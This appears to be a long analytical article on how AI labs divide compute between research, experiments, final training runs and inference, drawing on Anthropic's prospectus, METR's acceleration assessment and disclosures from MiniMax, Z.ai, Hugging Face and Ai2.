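The longer record fits the crowding-out story better. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million. Even if serving those customers cost twice what they paid, it took less than a fifth of the compute budget. Serving free users could raise that share, but R&D probably still accounted for at least three-quarters of the total. R&D's share therefore fell as Anthropic turned from a research lab with few customers into a large business. It then stopped falling, or rose, while revenue was growing fastest.

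The spending figures also help check Anthropic's chip count, which Epoch AI based on a memo by OpenAI. If the fleet grew smoothly from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100-equivalents during 2025, it could have supplied about 4.9 billion chip-hours. A cost of $6.6 billion to $6.8 billion would then work out to roughly $1.35 per H100-equivalent hour. The same calculation for OpenAI in 2025 gives a little over $2.

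Anthropic may have paid less. It rents many of Google's TPUs, chips that Google designs for its own data centres, and these can cost less for the same peak speed. Alternatively, the memo may have overstated the size of the fleet. At $2 an hour, Anthropic's spending would have paid for an average of about 380,000 H100-equivalents during the year, a third fewer than the smooth-growth estimate implies.

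Anthropic proposed to sell 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, which could pay for about a year and a half of compute at the third quarter's rate.

### One week in July

The prospectus divides compute by cost over six months. Anthropic had already published a different kind of breakdown, covering a single week, on 17 September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs track three things: how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how the lab allocates its compute.

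EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from 13 to 20 July 2026, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and safety work used about 6%. The categories can overlap because Claude can do safety research too, so between 82% and 88% of R&D compute went to work in neither category.

If R&D took two-thirds of compute spending, as it did in the first half, Anthropic was spending between $290 million and $510 million a week on R&D compute in mid-July. The lower figure is based on second-quarter spending and the higher one on third-quarter spending. Given the shares above, safety work would have cost $17 million to $30 million that week, and AI-driven R&D $35 million to $60 million.

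Neither percentage separates final training runs from experiments. The 82–88% could include both the run that produces the next Claude model and thousands of ablations, and the two shares would be the same whether that run took 5% of R&D compute or 60%. The total does seem to include frontier training, because Anthropic refers to it when explaining safety research's share. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautions that this share doesn't show how much effort goes into safety research, which usually needs far less compute than training frontier models.

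The prospectus offers weak evidence about the share spent on final runs. A run costing $1 billion, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would be at most 17% of first-half R&D compute if R&D accounted for two-thirds of compute spending. Anthropic would have had to complete three such runs in six months for final runs to make up half of R&D compute. That can't be ruled out, because it released several models in 2026, but smaller models and updates usually cost much less than a flagship.

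### How to read the 12% and the 6%

The 12% could cover only the compute Claude uses as an agent, when it reads code and plans experiments, or it could also include the much larger amount used by any training runs it launches. Under the narrower count, AI-driven R&D would be mostly inference. The broader count would include experiments that a human researcher might have run anyway.

IT之家 describes how Anthropic built its separate index of automation. The company sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and listed about 15,000 model-development tasks. It grouped these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the result on Epoch AI's proposed scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

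By this index, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy. The index measures work rather than chip use, which may be why 26% is so much higher than 12%. Writing code or analysing results takes few chips, while a large training run with a human in charge takes thousands. The index also relies on Claude's judgement of its own role, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact figure.

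The safety share depends heavily on what the company counts as safety work. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, clearly counts. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify, because it makes the model safer but is also part of the post-training that every commercial model needs. If the 6% leaves out such training, a broader definition could raise it considerably without any change in how Anthropic uses its compute.

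A week is also short compared with a final training run, which can last three months or more. If a run began just after the measurement, took 40% of the R&D chips and displaced all other work in proportion, safety's share would fall from 6% to 3.6% with no change in the company's priorities. Safety's share would be higher than 6% in a week without a final run if one was already under way in mid-July. If Claude's part in the research kept growing as quickly as the index suggests, the 12% figure was out of date by the time Anthropic published it.

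Weekly figures over a year would remove most of the timing problem, but not the problem of definitions. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that labs publish such figures regularly and that outside auditors check them. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data, including these measurements, but that doesn't guarantee the data will be published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

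## What more experiment compute buys: the dispute over Anthropic's faster progress

A lab with more R&D compute can train a larger model or run more experiments. Experiments are the better use only if they speed up progress enough to outweigh the benefit of a larger training run. Anthropic, which devoted about two-thirds of its compute to R&D in the first half of 2026, let outsiders measure how quickly its models were improving, and they found that the pace had roughly doubled. Researchers disagree about how much of the speedup came from AI assistance and how much from the compute used for extra experiments.

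### METR's measurement

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on staffing, AI use and training compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a longer list of the data, which includes separate metrics for pretraining and RL, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

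The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the index | 1.1–2.9 times |
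| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny relays two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the results from public models alone could reflect one jump followed by progress at the old rate.

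All these figures are for well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it's unclear how well the figures apply to more complex work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The public can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

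The cause of the faster progress matters under Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" if progress is twice as fast as before and the plausible cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Her conclusion is less secure if compute caused much of the speedup.

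### Why more labour calls for more compute

METR had ruled out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's faster progress, but not the compute used for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues that AI assistance would have given Anthropic a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute, and that after allowing for this, AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

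He uses a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Software progress here means improvements in methods and data that make a model perform better for the same training compute. Labour includes work by people and by AI. With the same labour and a tenth of the compute, research would be about 2.8 times slower.

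Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one way to understand the claim that AI multiplies effective labour by K. If K is 4, the lab would be just as happy to lose its AI tools and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, without tiring.

The progress the lab gets from one more unit of compute is proportional to 0.45 × (labour ÷ compute)^0.55, so it depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. When AI multiplies labour by K, an extra unit of compute yields K^0.55 times as much progress as before. If the price of compute and the value of progress haven't changed, the lab should keep adding compute until the last unit is worth only what it costs. That happens when the ratio returns to its original value, at which point the lab has K times as much compute.

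The same reasoning works for any equation in which doubling both inputs doubles the output, so it doesn't depend on the exponents. It assumes that the lab wants more progress. A lab that only wanted to keep its old rate of progress at the lowest cost would respond to AI by cutting both staff and compute.

With K times the labour and K times the compute, progress is K times as fast. If K is 3, labour contributes a factor of 1.83 and compute a factor of 1.64, which multiply to 3. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 0.80 × 0.55 = 44% for AI and 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% for R&D compute. The other 20% is the part METR didn't attribute to AI.

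Some of METR's interviews fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, mentions a researcher who says people can "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and another who is limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code. Both remarks describe a lab where experiments have become easy to write but still take a lot of compute to run.

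The disagreement is partly about how to divide the credit, because AI and compute each make the other more useful. In the example with K at 3, taking away the AI but leaving the extra compute would reduce the pace from 3 to 1.64, removing 68% of the increase. Taking away the extra compute but leaving the AI would remove 58%. If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made it useful, taking away the AI removes the whole increase. METR may have reasoned this way, and Tadepalli allows for that possibility, according to Barlark. In that case, the two would agree about what happened at Anthropic but describe it differently. They would still differ on a practical point, since under Tadepalli's account a limit on R&D compute would slow progress even if AI kept improving.

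### How large the AI speed-up must be

Cotra's calculation shows how much the answer depends on whether compute grew. She treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its methods. If software and training compute contributed equally to the old pace of progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software contributed two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

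She then gives labour and experiment compute equal exponents of 0.5, so labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's role, she takes a speed-up of two to three times, which implies four to nine times the labour. Her final estimate is about ten times the labour, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

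In that calculation, experiment compute grows no faster than before. If Anthropic had expanded it in step with labour, which is optimal in Tadepalli's model, two to three times the labour would have been enough at the start. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. If they are right, compute can't have kept up with labour, because 12 times as much of both would have produced far more than a doubling. But staff may be overestimating how much the tools help.

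### Rising chip prices and slow reallocation

The prediction that compute grows by the full factor K depends on the price of compute staying constant. Anthropic's extra chips cost more, because it paid a significant premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. It could instead have moved chips from serving customers to research, but it spent at most 18 cents on inference per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. Each dollar of inference compute it moved would therefore have cost it, on average, more than five dollars in sales.

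If the price of compute rises as the lab buys more, the lab stops adding compute sooner, and AI accounts for more of the progress. In the basic argument, AI's share of what labour and compute achieved together is 55%. According to Barlark's summary, that share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost of compute, the cost of the next unit, rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of the amount. Solving the equation gives 2.4. A 50% premium on some contracts wouldn't raise the cost nearly enough, but the loss of sales could if Anthropic had no other source of chips.

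Reallocating compute may also take time. AI could get 80% of the joint credit at a constant price only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment, measured on a logarithmic scale. With K at 4, that would mean Anthropic multiplied its R&D compute by 1.5 when it should have multiplied it by 4. Tadepalli finds this implausible a year into the acceleration, because he expects leading labs to revisit their compute allocation every month. But a lab can reassign only the chips it has, and getting new ones depends on contracts and data centres that take much longer.

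Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of how far its R&D compute spending rose above trend. R&D compute was already growing quickly before the acceleration, while the pace of progress stayed steady, so only growth above that trend can explain a faster pace. Between 2023 and the first half of 2025, Anthropic's total compute bill grew a little under fourfold a year. At that rate, it would have reached about $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the actual bill was $9.9 billion, 35% higher. If R&D's share of the bill also rose from 60% to 67%, R&D compute spending was about 1.5 times its trend.

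Suppose labour and compute together doubled the pace of software progress. In the 0.55/0.45 model, 1.5 times the compute contributes a factor of 1.2, which leaves a factor of about 1.67 for labour. AI then gets 74% of the joint credit, or about 80% if R&D's share of the bill didn't rise. Multiplying either figure by METR's 80% gives AI roughly 60% of the whole acceleration, which is between METR's figure and Tadepalli's 44%.

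This check uses spending in place of chip-hours, and because of the premium prices, compute grew less than spending did. It also assumes that Anthropic could have kept up fourfold growth without AI's help. If its purchases would otherwise have slowed, more of the compute was a response to AI, and Tadepalli's estimate is closer to the truth.

Another way to defend METR's 80% is to give labour a much larger exponent. According to Barlark, Tadepalli objects that a lab in this model spends on each input in proportion to its exponent, and that Epoch AI estimates that labs spend less on staff than on R&D compute. That implies a labour exponent below 0.55.

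### When labour can't replace compute

Greenblatt's equation builds in a moderate ability to substitute labour for compute. The economists' name for this form is Cobb-Douglas, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) makes the same assumption about scientists and compute. A more general form is the constant-elasticity production function:

research effort = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

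Here γ sets the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas form. Above 1, labour can increasingly replace compute, for instance when researchers choose their experiments more carefully. Below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, and at 0 the lab needs compute and labour in fixed proportions.

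The table applies this to a lab that starts with weights of 0.45 on compute and 0.55 on labour. Its last column repeats the test of rising prices and is exact only for small changes.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labour and the same compute | Price rise per doubling of compute at which AI gets 80% of the joint credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 5.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 2.4 times |
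| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 5.7 times |
| 0 | No increase | No rise is large enough |

If labour is a poor substitute for compute, Tadepalli's argument is stronger, because a lab that can't use its extra labour without more compute will buy the compute even at a steep price. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour would raise research effort only 2.2 times if compute stayed the same, so a software speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times would have been impossible without extra experiment compute. Easy substitution supports METR's argument, since a price rise of only 40% per doubling would be enough to produce the 80% figure for AI.

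The 2.58 comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute per employee rose faster than that ratio, as it would if labs could easily substitute compute for staff.

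They then tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments run at close to the size of the leading models. Chip-hours became cheaper over the decade, but the models grew so much that the price of each of these experiments rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

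Neither estimate is reliable. The first falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and below 1, to 0.89, with a different method of calculating compute prices. The greater weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

That report appears to be the source of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, and its training figure covers much more than final runs. Whitfill and Wu took training compute from estimates for individual models and divided it by three to get experiment compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other R&D compute in 2024 as on final training runs, so the assumed ratio of experiment to training compute could be too low by a factor of 27.

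An error of that kind affects the elasticity only if it changes over time, and at OpenAI the flagship's share of R&D compute seems to have fallen between 2024 and 2025. If experiments had also been taking a growing share in earlier years, compute per employee rose faster than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and their first estimate should be higher. The problem is worse for their second estimate, which fixes research compute at a third of training compute. That makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption, so the data can't show whether labs ran more or fewer of them as prices changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

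Past data may not settle the question, because the inputs grew together. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled progress up to 2025 by assuming that investment in compute also produces better algorithms. They measured progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. This length grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, as compute did, and in their model the two growth rates must be proportional. In such a model, progress at Anthropic could have sped up only if some kind of compute had grown faster. METR's data rule out training compute, so the explanation would have to be faster growth in experiment compute.

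A figure of 0.61 also appears in this debate, but Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it for how well one research task can replace another, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The compute in that paper runs AI researchers, not their experiments. The paper is still relevant to how labs divide their chips, because a lab that uses more AI researchers needs chips for them as well as for the experiments they propose.

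### Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones

The gap between 2.58 and roughly 0 comes from how an experiment is defined. If testing an idea on a small model shows whether it will work in a large one, cheap chips let a lab test many more ideas, and a clever researcher can shrink each test further. But if the test requires a nearly full-sized model, the compute it needs grows as fast as the flagship model does.

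Whitfill and Wu write the number of useful experiments as x × research compute ÷ training compute, where x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller experiments. A lab whose research compute equals one training run can test one idea at full size. If it can draw the same conclusion from a model trained with a thousandth of the compute, x is 1,000 and it can test a thousand ideas. They treat x as fixed, but AI that was better at designing small tests or interpreting their results would increase it, and labour would then be replacing compute after all.

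Small tests work for some purposes, but the ScaleRL experiments showed that short runs can favour methods with lower performance ceilings. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the broader problem that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that have more effect at larger scale. Small experiments would undervalue those innovations. Labs therefore need both small and large tests, and neither of Whitfill and Wu's two versions describes that mix.

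### Experiments or a larger run

Cotra's formula for capability can be extended to compare the two uses of R&D compute. Using 1% more compute for the final run raises the product of training compute and efficiency by 1%. In Greenblatt's model, using 1% more compute for experiments raises software progress by 0.45%. If methods become three times as efficient over the period, software progress is 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), so the extra experiments raise the product by about 0.5%. A lab that cared only about its next model would therefore do best to give experiments half as much compute as the final run.

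Real labs give experiments far more compute than this, and one good reason is that later models inherit better methods, while extra compute in a final run mainly improves one model. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that this makes software progress eight times as valuable to the lab. The best ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute is then about four to one, so the final run gets 20% of R&D compute. If software progress doubles in speed, the ratio doubles to eight to one and the final run's share falls to 11%. The final run then gets less compute than before unless total R&D compute grows to at least 1.8 times its previous level. Anthropic's compute bill roughly quadrupled in a year, so it could have shifted this far towards experiments and still trained larger models.

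Other things besides AI assistance can raise the return on experiments. The speed-up from AI assistance that METR measured began after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so it can't explain why that model's final training run was small. But new RL methods were also raising the return on experiments at the time, because they gave researchers many untested ideas, each of which might improve every later model.

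A bigger flagship model also increases the compute needed for full-scale tests, as GPT-4.5 did for RL. A lab with many ideas to test therefore has a reason to keep its flagship smaller than its chips would allow.

Faster progress also gives a lab more reason to delay its final training run. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run that starts three months later gets about 32% more from the same chips. If progress is twice as fast, so that methods become nine times as efficient each year, the gain is 73%. The lab would then do better to use its chips for experiments while it waits.

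## MiniMax and Z.ai: what two stock-market prospectuses revealed

Estimates of the final-run share at the big American labs rely partly on leaks or guesswork. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), two much smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their R&D compute spending in the prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026. They also publish most of their models, which makes the training compute easier to estimate. Denain and Wu used both sources to estimate a final-run share of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with about 10% for OpenAI in 2024.

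According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, MiniMax earns the most from Talkie, an AI companion app, and also sells a video generator, Hailuo AI. Z.ai sells its GLM language models, largely to companies and public bodies. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, and Z.ai's five largest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud companies, so cloud bills account for most of both companies' compute spending.

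Customers used little of that compute. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half. R&D took 79% of compute spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, compared with roughly half at OpenAI that year. Z.ai's inference bill is so small partly because about 85% of its revenue came from models installed on large corporate clients' premises, as Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong* reports. If final training runs were still a small part of the total at these companies, customer demand for chips can't be the reason.

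### From FLOP to dollars

Neither prospectus covers the whole of 2025, so Denain and Wu chose the latest twelve months available for each company. As in the OpenAI estimate, they allowed three months between spending and release. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with releases from October 2024 to September 2025.

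The lag matters a lot for Z.ai because without it the calculation would leave out both GLM-4.5, the 355-billion-parameter flagship released in July 2025, and GLM-4.6, released that September. But Z.ai may have paid for some of GLM-4.6's training after June, in which case counting its whole cost makes the final-run share slightly too high.

For most models, Denain and Wu took the training FLOP from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with this formula:

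cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The peak speed, 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, is the 16-bit figure for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H800 has slower memory and slower connections between chips, so they assumed 15–35% utilisation for pretraining, which is lower than Epoch AI usually assumes. The price is again $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. They counted a base model's training only once if the company also released a fine-tuned version of it.

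Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, shows how the formula works. Denain and Wu's median estimate of its cost is $18 million, which corresponds to about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP at the middle of their ranges. The calculation runs as follows:

- At 23% utilisation, one H800 performs about 8.2 × 10^17 operations an hour.
- Dividing 6.9 × 10^24 by that gives 8.5 million GPU-hours, or about 4,000 chips for three months.
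- At $2.12 an hour, those GPU-hours cost $18 million.

The FLOP figure is plausible for a video model, since Epoch AI's middle value for OpenAI's Sora Turbo was 10^25.

To estimate the uncertainty, Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each of 50,000 rounds, they drew a utilisation and a price from log-normal distributions whose 10th and 90th percentiles were the ends of the ranges above. They also drew a FLOP count for any model whose training compute was poorly known. For Hailuo 02, uncertainty about utilisation and price alone gives a 90% range of roughly $9 million to $36 million. Denain and Wu's range is wider, at $5 million to $51 million, because they also had to guess the FLOP count.

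The program used the same utilisation and price for all the models in a round. This keeps the ranges wide, because if utilisation is lower than expected, every model costs more. If the program had picked separate values for each of ten equally large models, most of the errors would have cancelled out and the 90% range for the total would have shrunk to about ±25%. Denain and Wu defend the shared values by arguing that prices and utilisation depend mostly on the market and the period. Their argument is more convincing for prices than for utilisation, which also depends on each model's design and size.

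The treatment of RL is less clear because the article gives two ranges for RL utilisation, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Their geometric midpoints are 10% and 3.2%, so the same RL costs about three times as much under the appendix's range. How much this changes the final-run share depends on how much of the training was RL. The table assumes the published shares use the main text's range and shows the effect of switching to the appendix's.

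| RL's share of the FLOP in every final run | Final runs cost | MiniMax's final-run share | Z.ai's final-run share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.05 times as much | 23.7% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 1.4 times as much | 32.5% | 17.7% |
| 30% | 2.1 times as much | 46.8% | 25.5% |

If the simulation already used 1–10%, which seems more likely, switching to the higher range would instead reduce the final runs' shares. With RL at 10% of the FLOP, Z.ai's share would fall to about 8.5%, and final runs remain a minority in every case.

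### Which year the spending figures describe

Denain and Wu report R&D compute spending of $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. These amounts don't seem to match the periods given for them. The $141 million is MiniMax's spending in calendar 2024. The company spent $142 million in the first nine months of 2025 alone, and about $180 million in the twelve months through September 2025.

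The 22.6% is probably still right, because Denain and Wu appear to have calculated it from the correct spending of $180 million, even though the article gives $141 million. They say that Hailuo 02's $18 million is about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total. If final runs were 22.6% of $180 million, they cost $41 million, and Hailuo 02 was 44% of that. If they were 22.6% of $141 million, they cost $32 million, and Hailuo 02 was 56% of that, which fits much less well. If Denain and Wu did divide by $141 million, the corrected share is 17.7%.

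Z.ai's $216 million has the same problem, because spending of $183 million in the first half of 2025 would leave only $33 million for the previous six months. This figure looks like the total for 2024 too. At Denain and Wu's exchange rate it is 1.56 billion yuan, or 71% of Z.ai's 2024 R&D expenses, which were about 2.19 billion yuan going by the growth rate in CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). Jiemian reports a similar share for the first half of 2025, when computing services made up more than 70% of R&D spending.

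If compute was 71% of Z.ai's R&D expenses throughout the period that Denain and Wu describe, the company spent about $290 million on compute, or $315 million with Epoch AI's higher figure for the first half of 2025. It is harder to tell which total the 12.3% is a share of. If it is $216 million, the final runs cost $27 million, and their corrected share of compute spending is 9%, or 8% with Epoch AI's figure.

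Z.ai's R&D compute figure also leaves out chips the company owns, as Denain and Wu acknowledge. Z.ai recorded about $38 million of depreciation on all its property and equipment in 2024. Even if all of that was for research chips, adding it to the $216 million would only reduce the share from 12.3% to 10.5%.

None of these corrections brings the final runs near half of R&D compute. That would require utilisation to average about 10% at MiniMax and less than 6% at Z.ai, or Denain and Wu to have badly underestimated the FLOP. These results are more reliable than the OpenAI estimate in that the R&D spending comes from the companies' own accounts, but less reliable in that MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single model whose size is a guess.

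### How much depends on Hailuo 02

Denain and Wu defend their estimate for Hailuo 02 by noting that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and that companies tend to spend more on training models that matter more to their business. This is only a rough check, because Talkie brought in slightly more revenue than Hailuo, and Hailuo's revenue may be a result of the model's quality rather than a reason MiniMax spent more on training it.

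Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's median final-run share falls to 12.2% (90% range 6.4% to 23.5%), almost the same as Z.ai's. The 12.2% is too low for a fair comparison because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments in the total. If Hailuo accounted for 30% of MiniMax's R&D compute (an invented figure), the final-run share for the rest would be about 17%.

The share changes more if Hailuo stays in the calculation and only its cost varies. The other final runs cost roughly $22 million, so final runs make up 15% of MiniMax's $180 million if Hailuo 02 cost $5 million, and 41% if it cost $51 million.

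### Whether followers need fewer experiments

Denain and Wu expected followers to skip many experiments and put more of their R&D compute into final training runs, because followers can copy what worked for the leaders. They can learn from publications, rumours and researchers who change employers, or by examining how a leading model behaves or distilling it. Just knowing that something is possible can also help.

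Copying can be quick. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team with little information about the design built a model that scored 80.3% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, with about half the training compute. Similarly, several other labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, took perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

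MiniMax fits the hypothesis. Its final-run share is about twice OpenAI's, and it had an unusually good opportunity to learn from a leader. Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than it accused DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese lab, of extracting. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, the total would be 130 billion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's reasoning skills on to smaller models.

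Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. It may also have trained on Claude's outputs, since the AI testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence, because a model could learn to do that from AI-written text on the web.

A comparison of one leader with two followers can't settle much. Even if final-run shares were unrelated to a lab's position, the leader would have the lowest share of the three a third of the time. The uncertainty about each company's share is also larger than most of the differences between the companies, and the OpenAI figure covers an earlier period.

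The prediction is not clear-cut, because training on Claude's outputs can reduce both the number of experiments a follower needs and the size of the final run needed to reach the same performance. If both halve, the final-run share stays the same. The share also depends on release policy, since a company that publishes nearly everything it trains will have a higher share than one that keeps large models to itself, even if both run the same number of experiments.

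Two weeks later, Epoch AI used the same estimates to argue that copying doesn't remove the need for experiments. On Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax spent $3.40 on other R&D compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs, and Z.ai spent $7.10. Followers still have to work out which of the leaders' methods are real improvements and how to make them work. Even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leaders kept advancing. The leaders can copy too, especially from Chinese labs that publish their models.

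The ratios show that followers still need many experiments, but not how many they avoid by copying. MiniMax spent about $140 million on R&D compute outside its final training runs, roughly 3% of the $4.5 billion that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, so its experiments were far fewer or far smaller. Its final runs were smaller by a similar factor, so the ratio of experiments to final runs differed much less between the two companies. Some of the difference in experiments may be due to copying, and some to MiniMax having much less money and less capable models to develop.

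A follower that uses distillation also still has to run some of the most expensive experiments itself. Epoch AI, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that a model can't learn to reason well across many kinds of tasks from another model's outputs alone, and also needs large-scale RL on its own attempts. The follower therefore has to build the tasks and the training system, then test them on its own chips.

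## Hugging Face and Ai2: open projects that published their experiment costs

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), a non-profit research institute, have each published a breakdown by activity of the GPU-hours behind an open model. The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai give a total for R&D compute but don't show what the experiments were. The final run of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 took 63% of the listed hours, while the final runs of Ai2's Olmo 3 took 18%. The Olmo 3 figure is within the 10–23% that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, so open projects don't always put a larger share into their final runs than those companies do.

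### SmolLM3's compute bill

SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. Hugging Face trained it on 11 trillion tokens, which by the 6-FLOP rule takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4.5. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) breaks down the compute as follows:

| Activity | Chips | Days | GPU-hours | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
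| Main pretraining run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 | 63.2% |
| Pretraining ablations | 192 | 15 | 69,120 | 15.8% |
| Mid-training ablations | 192 | 10 | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3, then 4 | 46,080 | 10.5% |

Everything except the main run adds up to 161,280 GPU-hours. The playbook's text gives 20 days for the pretraining ablations, not the 15 in the table, which would reduce the main run's share to 60%. The table leaves out post-training.

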